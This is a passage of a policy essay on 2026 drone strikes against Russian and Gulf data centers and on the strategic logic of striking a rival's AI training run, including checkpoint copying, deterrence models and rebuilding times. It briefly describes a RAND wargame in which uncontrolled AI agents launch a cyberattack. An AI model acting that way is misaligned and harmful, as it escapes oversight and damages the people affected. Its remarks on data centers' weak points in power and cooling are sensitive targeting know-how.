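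Kyiv called its strikes on Yandex retaliation, according to *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). It was the first time Ukraine had included data centers in its campaign against the Russian economy. Ukraine first struck 15 days after the first Russian attack, and within another three days it had hit three of Yandex's five data centers.

The Balakovo data center was due to open in early 2027 with about 120,000 servers, more than any other Sberbank site. The attack on the city killed one person and damaged several homes, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). The strike somewhat resembles Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, which also came before the site opened, but Israel faced a deadline because bombing a fueled reactor could have spread radioactive material. A data center is no more dangerous to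 bomb once it is running, and it then has more chips to destroy, so Ukraine could have waited if it only wanted to do as much damage as possible.

Russia's digital development ministry responded by saying it was discussing better protection with the military. A decree President Vladimir Putin issued in August already let the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. Alexander Kots, a Russian military blogger, praised Sberbank for protecting its assets better than Yandex, because the bank said all its services were working normally after the strike. But the Balakovo building was still under construction, so the strike probably had few services to interrupt. The bank may also have overstated how well its services were working. Meduza's *Users start reporting outages in Sberbank services after Ukrainian drone attack* (2026) reports that users in Moscow, St. Petersburg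 and other places complained of failed payments and problems with online banking that day, though the timing doesn't prove that the drones were responsible.

On October 11 Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to an "energy ceasefire". He gave no details, and Ukraine reported a Russian attack on a power plant in Kharkiv that evening, according to *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an ‘energy ceasefire’* (Blann, Morton and Binkley, 2026). Three days later Ukraine hit the Balakovo site, which is near a nuclear plant and a hydroelectric plant. Neither plant reported damage, but homes nearby lost power, and the drones may have hit a local grid facility. Large data centers need so much electricity that companies often build them beside power stations, so it would be difficult for an agreement to protect one kind of target and leave the other open to attack.

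By October 22, data centers had become the latest targets in Russia's and Ukraine's air campaigns, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune published as *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). Ukraine's retaliatory strikes had not visibly led to a truce on data centers. In mid-November, the attacks were still adding to Russian AI developers' shortages of chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

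### Was Ukraine aiming at Russian AI?

Reuters reported that the Ukrainian strikes appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, in an article KSL republished as *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. The three Yandex sites held all three supercomputers that the company uses to train its models, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. The Balakovo data center was going to house Russia's largest supercomputer.

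The pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. If Ukraine had picked three of Yandex's five data centers at random, it would have had a 30 percent chance of hitting both sites with supercomputers. The strike on Balakovo strengthens the case, but Balakovo was also the biggest data center in Russia and an obvious target for anyone attacking the economy.

The first strike is especially hard to interpret because the Sasovo data center shares a site with a factory that makes pipe-threading machines and also serves as a production base for defense companies. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Ukraine had been aiming at the factory or the computers. A government that loses a training run to an attack on a shared site could have the same doubt, and might wrongly assume that its enemy was trying to stop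 its AI program.

Even if Ukraine was aiming at AI, it was not trying to prevent a breakthrough. Sberbank estimates that Russian models are up to nine months behind the best American and Chinese ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that a university close to the Kremlin puts the gap at as much as three to five years. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which date from 2020. The Council expects the strikes to have little effect on the worldwide race, but says they will probably set Russia back further because sanctions make the chips hard to replace. An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), went further and said that the strikes had derailed AI research.

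Nobody outside Russia seems to know how many chips it lost. As of mid-October, neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether any supercomputers were damaged. Photographs of a burning roof don't show whether the racks underneath still work. American planners had the same worry about China's reactors in 1964. This uncertainty hardly matters in a war of attrition, because the attacker can send more drones. It would matter a great deal to a government trying to stop one dangerous training run, which might feel it had to attack again to be sure.

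### Easy to find and hard to move

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, data centers are easy targets because they are very large, they cannot move, and their systems depend on one another.

A typical data center has covered about 100,000 square feet. The one at Balakovo was to cover more than six times that, and those that train the most advanced models can be even bigger. Drones do not have to be very accurate to hit something that large.

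The owner of a data center also cannot move it out of danger. In October 2026 the United States moved B-1 bombers out of Britain, much as it had brought bombers home from exposed bases in the 1950s. Moving a data center would take years, and few sites are suitable. Owners also tend to reveal the location themselves. Yandex had published that two of its supercomputers were at Sasovo, and in September, weeks before the strike, employees there showed off the equipment and said where they worked.

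The third feature matters most to an attacker with only a few small warheads. A cluster of AI chips needs constant power and cooling, so destroying transformers, generators or cooling equipment can stop thousands of undamaged chips from working. Brookings makes this point about large computing clusters in general, and the damage in the Gulf supports it, including in Bahrain, where the drone caused damage without hitting the building.

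This kind of damage could be useful to a government trying to interrupt a training run without destroying the chips. If an attack destroyed only a few transformers, the owner would still have expensive hardware to protect, which would give both sides a reason to stop there. But fires spread and sprinklers ruin electronics, so an attacker cannot count on doing only the damage it intended. The owner also could not tell, during the fire, that the attacker had meant to limit the damage.

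Owners can add stronger walls, jamming equipment and air defenses, or build underground. Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may not reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the fence. If so, the strike model's values for hardened sites are too optimistic for anything short of a deep bunker, because attacking a reinforced building with a swarm might cost only slightly more than attacking an ordinary one.

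Mazarr's advice to disperse and duplicate AI systems looks better after these attacks. Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites after losing the use of a building in Kyiv. According to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026), Yandex moved much of its work away from Sasovo on the first day, although its network connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal. Ukraine then hit two more Yandex sites, and, as in Bahrain, spare capacity helped only while the attacker did not strike it.

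### Civilian services in the same buildings

At least two of the Yandex sites handled everyday cloud services as well as AI work. When they failed, Russians had trouble making payments, sending email and navigating. Yandex reported disruption to its taxi and food delivery businesses. After the first strike, the websites of Russian Railways and several regional governments had outages. After the second, Yandex said it was very difficult to predict when the equipment would be working again, according to a statement quoted in Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). By the time the third site went down on October 11, dozens of Yandex's cloud services were having problems, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline* (2026).

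Busy, general-purpose data centers looked like the best hostages earlier, and Yandex's fit that description very well. Their importance to daily life did not protect them. Ukraine probably chose them partly because so many people depended on them, since harming the enemy's economy is much of the reason for attacking in a war of attrition.

Running AI and civilian services in the same building also makes it harder to keep an attack limited. A rival that stopped a training run there would also cut off people's bank payments, and the public would see this as an attack on the whole country. The victim's government would then face pressure to respond on the same scale. Putting AI in separate buildings would spare civilians, but, like putting data centers in remote places, it would make an attack easier to order.

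### Hostages in a war already under way

In the strike model, a government attacks a data center because it fears the AI inside. Iran, Russia and Ukraine do not seem to have had that fear, so under the model none of them would have attacked. They attacked because the damage itself was worth something to them.

A small change to the model allows for this. Suppose an attacker expects no breakthrough and just wants to hurt the enemy, and let *k* be the weight it gives to the enemy's losses compared with its own. As before, an attack on exposed sites destroys compute worth 20 on average, and there is an even chance of a reply that costs the attacker 20. The two countries are already at war, so there is hardly any diplomatic damage left to suffer, and the direct cost is only 0.5. Attacking is worthwhile when

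20k > 0.5 + (0.5 × 20)

which means when *k* is above about 0.53. A government that minds its own losses less than twice as much as it values the enemy's will attack. If it expects to lose its own data centers anyway, *k* only has to be above 0.025.

By the fall of 2026 Russia and Ukraine had long been attacking each other's refineries, power stations and ports, and each could reasonably expect data centers to be next. Russia had good reason to hesitate, because Yandex's and Sberbank's data centers were valuable and within reach of Ukrainian drones, and sanctions made their chips very hard to replace. Russia struck Ukrainian data centers anyway. It may have underestimated Ukraine's willingness or ability to retaliate against its own, or it may have thought the exchange worth the losses.

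This is the most direct evidence so far that exposed data centers can fail as hostages. It weakens the case for agreed exposure between the United States and China less than it might seem to, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine and suffered most of the consequences, so attacking a few more buildings changed little. For two nuclear powers at peace, the first strike on a data center might start the war, and its direct cost would be far higher than 0.5. The events of 2026 are much better evidence of what would happen to data centers after such a war had begun. Each side would have strong reasons to destroy the other's, and an agreement about exposure would probably not survive the fighting.

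None of the attacks hit the homeland of a leading AI power. Amazon's data centers were in Bahrain and the UAE, so Iran could hit them without bombing American soil, and America's nuclear weapons evidently did not protect them. Striking a data center in Texas would be much more dangerous, so the Gulf attacks are poor evidence that anyone would dare to do it.

The 2026 strikes are better evidence about the AI data centers that American companies are building abroad. In May 2025 Trump announced agreements to build some of the most advanced ones in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A rival worried about a model in training there could attack the site with less fear of nuclear war than if the same machines were in Texas. A treaty between the United States and China would have to settle whether such sites count as American. If it left them out, the easiest place to start a fight over AI would be a third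 country that had no part in the agreement.

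## A rival's training run about to finish

None of the governments that attacked data centers in 2026 seems to have done so to prevent a dangerous breakthrough. No government is known to have faced the choice of whether to attack for that reason, so this section uses a hypothetical case. Suppose a government learns that its rival has started training a model that may be able to take over AI research. The run fills one large data center, which the two countries have agreed to leave open to attack, and the rival expects the run to take 100 days.

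The data center is on the rival's own soil. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that most American and Chinese data centers will be built at home, and that this will protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks. The data center is also very large, because training can take more than 100,000 chips. *Data Center Warfare* predicts that a single run could soon need a gigawatt of power, enough for a city.

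### Why the last day matters

All that machinery produces a fairly small file. A model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The owner could send a copy to another city in under an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

If the rival keeps everything in one building until the run ends, a strike on day 99 can destroy the only copy. By day 101 there may be copies in fifty places, and the attacker can only target the compute needed to run the model. Running a finished model takes about half as much power as a training site uses, according to *Data Center Warfare*, and the owner can spread that compute out because each running copy uses only a few chips. To stop the model, the attacker would have to destroy much of the country's computing capacity. That is closer to the campaign against hundreds of targets that Mazarr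 thought neither country could carry out without nuclear weapons.

In the strike model, an attack on an exposed site has a full cost of 12 and works 80 percent of the time, so it looks worthwhile once the chance of a breakthrough passes 15 percent. Suppose that copying the weights cuts the attack's chance of success to 10 percent. Even if a breakthrough were certain, the attack's full cost of 12 would then exceed the expected loss of 10 that it prevents. Copying the weights over a weekend could therefore make an attack no longer worthwhile, even though the site and the weapons haven't changed.

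For most of the run, this gives the worried government a reason to wait. In week 2 it knows almost nothing about the model, and a strike would destroy only two weeks of computing. In week 7 it may have picked up some hints, and a strike would destroy half the work. By week 13 it knows as much as it will learn in time to act, and a strike would destroy nearly everything. The pressure to strike is therefore concentrated in the last few days.

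It also starts before day 100, because outsiders won't know exactly when the run will end. If the run is equally likely to finish at any time between day 90 and day 110, an attack on day 100 has an even chance of coming too late. A government that will accept only a 10 percent chance of being late has to attack by day 92.

The owner can work this out too, so it has reason to conceal the finishing date, stop a little early and get copies out of the building as soon as it can. It may also cut short its safety tests. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that outside testers were getting only days or weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage blames this partly on commercial competition, and fear of a missile would be a much stronger reason to hurry.

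According to the study by Burdette and Demelash that Clark quotes, leaders who expect fast and lasting change are the most likely to attack. A rival's training run in week 13 can make that expectation feel urgent, because the expected shift in power seems close and an attack will soon no longer work. But the consequences of attacking have hardly changed since week 1, and the deadline doesn't make nuclear retaliation less frightening.

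### Copies saved along the way

The case so far assumes that nothing leaves the building until the run is over. But developers save snapshots called checkpoints throughout training so that they can resume after a fault. A checkpoint is bigger than the finished weights because it also stores records that training needs. For a model of this size it might be 30 terabytes, which would take less than seven hours to send over the same connection.

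Suppose the rival has a second data center elsewhere that is a quarter as fast, and it moves the training run there on the day of the attack. The table shows how much later than planned the model is finished.

| Day of the strike | Delay if no copy has left the site | Delay if a copy leaves every week |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 315 days | 259 days |
| 50 | 350 days | 154 days |
| 92 | 392 days | 28 days |
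| 101 | None | None |

Waiting increases the damage an attacker can do if the owner keeps no outside copies, but greatly reduces it if the owner makes copies weekly. If the attack comes on day 92, for example, the owner has a copy from day 91 and only nine days of training left, which the slower site can finish in 36 days.

A government that wanted to gain at least six months, the delay Delaney used in his forecast, would have to attack by day 42, before the sixth weekly copy left the site. Checkpoints make the deadline more than eight weeks earlier, when even the owner may have only a forecast of what the model will be able to do. If the government lets day 42 pass, the pressure to attack eases. A strike in week 13 would gain it little, so it would not face the rush to attack in the last few days that occurs in the simpler case.

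Which of these cases applies depends on where the owner keeps its checkpoints, which outsiders can hardly see. The owner might keep them in one building because every extra copy could be stolen too. It might equally have sent copies to three cities. A government that can't tell may assume the worst and treat day 42 as its deadline, even if no copy ever left the building.

The owner could ease this by announcing that it has copies elsewhere. If it does so on day 60, the rival learns that it is too late to gain much from an attack. But announcing on day 1 that copies will leave every week would give the rival a reason to attack quickly.

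Off-site checkpoints are also a serious gap in the proposal for agreed exposure. They provide much of the protection of a bunker at almost no expense, and a satellite can't photograph them. If an agreement banned bunkers but allowed copies, the buildings would stay exposed, but attacking them would become less and less useful. A ban on copies as well would be nearly impossible to check, and if both sides somehow obeyed it, the last week of a training run would become dangerous again.

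### A model that is never quite finished

The end of the main run is also less definite than in the invented case. As Brundage describes the current method, a model first learns from huge amounts of text, then practices by trial and error on increasingly hard problems (reinforcement learning). Much of what a rival fears, such as skill at AI research, may appear only in the second stage.

On day 100, then, the model may not yet be dangerous, but its owner can copy the weights that day and continue the training somewhere else. So the other government may get its first good evidence of danger several weeks after its best opportunity to attack has passed. If it understands this, it will have to judge the model by what later training might add, which is a much more speculative reason to start a war.

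The deadline is less final if the rival will train more models after this one. Suppose the government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that one of the rival's next four models will be the dangerous one, with each equally likely. If a strike would stop only the current run, the government weighs the 10 percent chance that this run is the dangerous one, which is below the threshold of 15 percent. If the first three models are harmless, the chance for the fourth rises only to about 14 percent. The government therefore never attacks, although it would have attacked at once if it had assigned the whole 40 percent to a single run.

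That is some comfort if, as Mazarr expects, AI improves in many small steps. But all four runs may need the same data center. If destroying it would stop them all, the government can weigh the full 40 percent against the downsides of attacking, and it has reason to attack before the first run finishes. Concentrating compute in a few exposed places, as one supporter of MAIM suggested, makes this more likely. The later runs may also be more dangerous if each model helps to design the next, in which case a government could reasonably let the early runs finish and study the resulting models.

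The developers' knowledge also survives bombing. In 1964 Robert Johnson warned that China's scientists and laboratories would survive an attack on its nuclear plants. An AI company's researchers would likewise probably remember what worked. If what they remembered let the rival repeat the run with half the computing, and there were no copies elsewhere, a strike on day 92 would delay the rival by 192 days instead of 392.

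This makes an attack less useful, which should raise the threshold for one. It also gives a ruthless government a reason to target people. Assassins had killed several Iranian nuclear scientists long before anyone bombed Fordow. The agreement leaves only buildings open to attack, but if the knowledge matters more, a government serious about stopping a project may not be satisfied with attacking buildings.

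### A deadline that exposure makes worse

The best argument for agreed exposure was that it would spare governments a deadline for attacking, like the one Barak described when Iran was moving centrifuges under a mountain. Countries might be able to agree not to bury data centers, because burying one takes years and is hard to hide. But a finished model is a file that a few engineers can copy in an hour without anyone outside noticing. The end of a training run therefore sets a deadline much like the fueling of the Osirak reactor, after which Israel said it could no longer attack.

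The deadline remains when sites are exposed, and a government loses more by missing it than it would if both sides had hardened their sites. Suppose nothing has left the site and the government thinks a breakthrough is 50 percent likely. Under the earlier assumptions, attacking an exposed site just before the run ends prevents an expected loss of 40 but brings a loss of 12, for a net gain of 28. If both sides had hardened their sites, the attack would prevent an expected loss of 15 but bring a loss of 13.75, for a net gain of only about 1.

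Supporters could reply that the rival will foresee this and not begin the run. MAIM is meant to work that way, and it may do so on day 1, when the rival has little invested. By day 92, the threat has already failed to deter the rival from starting. The rival is then about a week from a result it thought was worth the risk three months earlier, so a warning is unlikely to change its mind.

A government whose rival is about to finish a training run might even consider striking first. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked because the other may think it is close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack before the other does. Schelling's loop was weak in the earlier model because bombing the rival's data centers doesn't protect one's own. But if both countries have runs under way, a government that expects to lose its own has a further motive to strike,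 because the loss would leave its rival alone in front. Destroying the rival's data center wouldn't save its own, but it would leave the two countries about level.

### What outsiders can see

Satellites can show a government that a rival has built a huge data center and that its cooling equipment is running at a high load. They can't show whether the chips are training one frightening model, running thousands of small experiments or answering customers' questions, or how far along a training run is. In the invented case, the government knew that a run had started and roughly how long it would last. A real government would need a spy or a hacker to learn this.

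The critique in AI Frontiers lists several reasons why observation could fail. MAIM relies heavily on watching chips, compute and data centers, but better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter just as much, and they aren't physically visible. A government that counted only chips would have missed R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It was built for much less money than comparable American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

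Counting chips can also cause false alarms. In an example from the critique, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Hendrycks and colleagues know that governments need to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. The AI Frontiers critique questions whether either government would do so accurately and in time. With only 100 days, a correct report that arrives three weeks late may be of little use.

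The two countries are hard to watch in different ways. At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, some of them at several sites, which makes them hard to track even though their security is poor. Leading Chinese firms have close ties to their government and are probably harder to infiltrate, but they have increasingly published their models. Outsiders can study a published model to learn what the company could do when it finished training that model, but they learn little about what the company is training now.

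Chinese secrecy also leaves room for suspicions that nothing can settle. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Atlantic Council analyst Webster suggests that a vast military complex under construction near Beijing could hide a data center for developing AGI. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government with a secret program would try to hide the evidence. That is true, so finding nothing there cannot rule out a secret program, and a nervous official could apply the same reasoning to any large building in China.

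Spying might settle some of these doubts, but it creates others. A hacker who can read the progress of a training run may also be able to steal the model, and the owner cannot tell which the hacker came for. An owner that fears sabotage also has reason to spread false reports that understate its progress. If the rival discovers the deception, it will trust later reassurances less, including true ones.

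In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that this kind of uncertainty is the main danger, and that the period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. Missiles can be seen and counted, while progress in AI is hidden in data, private computing clusters and code that its owners can copy, conceal or reveal selectively. States that can't judge each other's capabilities assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. Kreps therefore thinks a faster race could be safer if it were also more open, with governments tracking compute, auditing hardware and measuring electricity use.

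Those measures would partly help in the invented case. Electricity use could reveal that a big data center had been running at full capacity for weeks, and an audit could confirm how many chips it had. Neither would show what the model could do on day 42. Kreps also wants more published test results, which would help more, but the owner of a potentially decisive model has the strongest reason to withhold them. She admits that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not.

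Kreps's argument for speed is weaker when there is a deadline. A shorter period of uncertainty leaves less time for something to go wrong, but also less time to check a bad report. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners, and he warns that a government could feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent. They also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In 2025, Kreps estimated that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

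Brundage's date is close to the forecasts that AI Frontiers called credible, in which superintelligence arrives as early as 2027. A leader who accepts such forecasts has some reason to fear every large training run that a rival starts that year, because no one can tell from the forecasts which run will lead to superintelligence, or in which country.

### Planning to intervene

In August 2026 the American think tank CNAS recommended that Washington start preparing for this kind of decision. Its paper *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, divides the contest between the United States and China into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is on the cusp of it, in the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. The 100-day run belongs to the second phase. Stokes warns that the phases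 may blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct moment that outsiders can observe, which is likely if models improve through checkpoints, further training and successive releases.

He recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, run an exercise on when and how it might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI, and hold talks with China that include AGI. He thinks AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so.

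The possibility of bombing drew far more attention. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also discusses sabotage by whichever country is behind, and thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At an online event in early September, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He conceded that a strike could draw the two countries into a general war. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) reports that William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea reckless for that reason.

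Asking what evidence would justify an attack is sensible even for people who oppose one. A government that has never asked is more likely to act on a bad report in week 13. In 1964 American officials thought they knew which reactor would fuel China's first bomb, but they were wrong about the reactor and the date of the test. An exercise might show that no evidence Washington could realistically get would be good enough.

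Planning for strikes creates a problem because the other side hears about it. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, accepted that a think tank's report is not government policy but said that openly discussing military strikes on Chinese data centers poisons the atmosphere. WinFuture reported that Chinese state media likened the use of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

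The most detailed reply came from Hu Xijin (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*. Hu, a former editor of the state newspaper Global Times, wrote that he was speaking as a private citizen because officials don't discuss such showdowns in public. He said China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. It should first hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and also hit targets in the United States itself, if necessary with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. He wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He said he wanted to make hard-liners like Stokes afraid even to think about an attack.

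In the strike model, this is an attempt to raise the attacker's expected loss from wider retaliation. If American leaders expected a further loss of 60, their threshold for attacking an exposed site would rise from 0.15 to 0.90, enough to prevent nearly any strike. Hu does not speak for Beijing, but Washington would have to take the possibility of such retaliation seriously. But his choice of weapon, an intercontinental missile, is alarming because American radar operators could see it coming without knowing what kind of warhead it carried. A reply that China meant to be limited might therefore look like the start of a nuclear attack.

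Hu also wrote that Washington might take the risk if it believed China would not retaliate. So he and Stokes are both trying to prepare their countries for a crisis, and each gives the other's readers reason to expect one. A Chinese official who has read about the American exercise has a new reason to send checkpoints off-site early and keep quiet about when a run will end.

Stokes also recommends that the United States be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first, which could reduce some of the pressure to attack. The ease of copying creates the deadline, but it also means that a country that misses the deadline may be able to obtain a copy. If the government expects an even chance of stealing the weights soon enough to avoid the loss, the expected loss from the rival's success falls from 100 to 50, and the threshold for attacking an exposed site doubles to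 0.30.

Theft may be a poor substitute for an attack. Stokes has admitted, 华侨网 reports, that American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organized to steal technological secrets. Theft also does nothing about the fear that the rival will lose control of its model. But good spies could make it easier for a government that mainly fears being left behind to let the training run finish without attacking.

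### What players have tried so far

RAND has run exercises in which people play the senior officials who would advise an American president during an AI crisis. Each session takes two hours and involves 10 to 16 players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency". In it, the players first face a huge cyberattack on the United States that nobody can trace. About a week later in the game, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible.

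These players did not have to decide whether to bomb a rival's training run, so the exercise can't show how often people would choose to. But their responses depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. Those who suspected China favored measures that were incompatible with those favored by players who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI. An owner whose training run was sabotaged in its last week would also need to work out who was responsible before choosing a response, and would have very little time to do it.

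The players also wanted a way to analyze unfamiliar AI systems quickly, and many pointed out that most of the experts who could do this were employed by private companies. A president deciding whether a foreign model was dangerous enough to attack would need the same experts, many of whom would work for the foreign developer's competitors. They might overstate the danger even if they were being honest.

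An exercise of the kind Stokes proposes could use much the same format as RAND's, except that players would get their first briefing on day 42, with an uncertain report about the model and no idea whether copies have left the building. They would then face the earlier and less obvious deadline. With a first briefing on day 92, they could argue only about whether to attack before the weights escape. Running the game from both sides would also be useful, since the team that owns the data center has to decide what to reveal and when.

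## Rebuilding after a strike

How long an attack delays a training run depends at least as much on the victim's spare parts, chip suppliers and power company as on the bombs. Some strategists now want AI to be able to "ride out" a first strike and still be usable afterward, as Cold War planners wanted for bombers and missiles.

### The Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller think the United States should worry less about who reaches AGI first and more about avoiding a disaster on the way there. Their AGI Rideout strategy would make the American AI industry resilient enough that an enemy would expect to gain little from attacking it. The United States would also prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, so that a rival who got them first would have less reason to use them.

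*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous review of the plan posted on a blog, lists the measures, which include hardening, dispersing and duplicating AI infrastructure, protecting key people, and building defenses that use AI. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would help speed up countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for rivals' dangerous military uses of AI.

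Frelinger and Mueller reject an all-out race because it would succeed only if five things went right. According to the review, the United States would have to reach AGI first, turn it into power quickly, and then keep a lasting monopoly. Rivals would have to refrain from attacking in the meantime, and American society would have to cope with the upheaval. Each condition may be plausible, but if each had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third.

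They don't propose slowing the race either, since one of their aims is to avoid disrupting American technological progress. Resilience also has a practical advantage over a slowdown, because a country can stock spare parts without a rival's consent.

The review's most serious objection is that AI might improve itself so fast that riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. Intact data centers would do little to help a country whose rival had gained a permanent lead in a few weeks. Rideout also does nothing to stop a rival from losing control of its own system. It would work much better if AI progressed gradually than in the scenario MAIM's supporters fear.

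The review also objects that Frelinger and Mueller doubt anyone can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet rely on a new intelligence center to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. This seems less contradictory than the review suggests, because a new weapon usually has to be tested and deployed, which gives spies more to see than a model's improving scores.

The review also warns that Beijing could see American hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance. The strike model gives some support to that interpretation, because a country whose own data centers are safe has less to lose by attacking.

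### Three ways to avert an attack

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three types. A government can make an attack likely to fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or make peace more attractive.

Ways to make an attack fail include active defenses, concealment, hardening and the ability to recover. Recovery depends on having spare capacity, some of which might be in allied countries, and on having no single part whose loss would stop everything. Mueller also includes striking an enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, though between the United States and China such a strike could itself start a major war.

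These protections don't depend on anyone believing a threat, since they are in place before the enemy decides whether to attack. But the owner has to pay for them in advance, and protecting most of an AI industry may achieve little if the enemy can attack the rest. Companies may also resist measures that make their data centers less efficient.

Deterring attacks by threatening retaliation can be cheaper for a country that already maintains powerful armed forces, but it works only if the attacker expects to be identified. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because American sensors are good and very few countries could carry out such a raid. A hacker, a saboteur or a bribed employee might leave much less evidence.

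Mueller adds that an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage. This is less reassuring if the damage comes in the last week of a training run. He considers better tools for tracing attacks clearly desirable, partly because they don't threaten anyone who hasn't attacked. Quick repairs, such as replacing a burned-out transformer, help even when the owner doesn't know who attacked.

Making peace more attractive could mean sharing technology, allowing more transparency or leaving data centers open to attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a country that started a disastrous war because its prospects in peace looked so bad. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race for good might reason the same way. Leaving data centers vulnerable could reassure them, but only if they believed an attack could do enough damage to restrain the United States.

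Agreed exposure therefore gives up much of the first approach for the sake of the third. As Mueller writes, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." But supporters describe the agreement mainly in terms of bunkers and concealment, and say much less about what an owner may do after an attack. An owner could give a data center thin walls and a published address, yet keep a warehouse full of spare equipment to rebuild it.

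### How long rebuilding takes

The largest new data centers go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and permits. Reaching a gigawatt of power has taken between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction at the sites Epoch AI has tracked.

A damaged building that is still standing should take less time to restore. Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to install the racks and connect the network. In 2024, xAI turned an old appliance factory in Memphis into a working data center in 122 days. The investment firm BOND quotes xAI as saying that others had told it to expect 24 months.

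Chips are expensive, but they may not take an American company very long to replace. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large Chinese data center in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used for AI. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, so Colossus 2 must have the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

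In the third quarter of 2026, the American chip supplier Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Broadcom could match the computing power of Colossus 2 in less than eight weeks. But those chips already have buyers, and software written for one kind of chip may not run well on another. Eight weeks is therefore closer to a best case, in which the government gives the victim's orders priority.

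The owner could also borrow chips already in use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was at Google and Meta, or doing ordinary commercial work. A government could move some of those chips to an interrupted training run if a recent checkpoint had survived elsewhere. But chips scattered among many buildings are a poor substitute for one connected cluster, and other customers would lose their service.

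Electrical equipment is the bigger problem. A large data center needs power transformers to lower the grid's high voltage to a usable level, and manufacturers usually build each one to order. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that waits have grown from about six months to more than two years since about 2022. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* gives an average wait of 128 weeks, from a spring 2025 survey, and 44 weeks for switchgear, which controls the current and isolates faults. For the biggest transformers, ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports waits of up to four years, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports three to five years.

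| What the owner has to replace | Approximate time in the United States |
|---|---|
| Chips equal to those in Colossus 2 | 8 weeks of Broadcom's output |
| Racks and networks in a standing building | 5 months |
| Switchgear | 10 months |
| A whole site of 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years |
| A large power transformer | 2.5 years on average, 3 to 5 for the biggest |
| A solar, wind or battery plant | 5 years |
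| A long-distance transmission line | 10 years |

The last two figures come from *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, an undated article that also says the wait for a gas turbine extends into the early 2030s. Restoring power will therefore be the slowest part of rebuilding if the attacker destroys a power station or a transmission line. If the grid connection survives, the owner will probably wait longest for transformers. An existing connection is valuable, and OpenAI's planned data center in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use a substation that already serves a factory there, according to Epoch AI.

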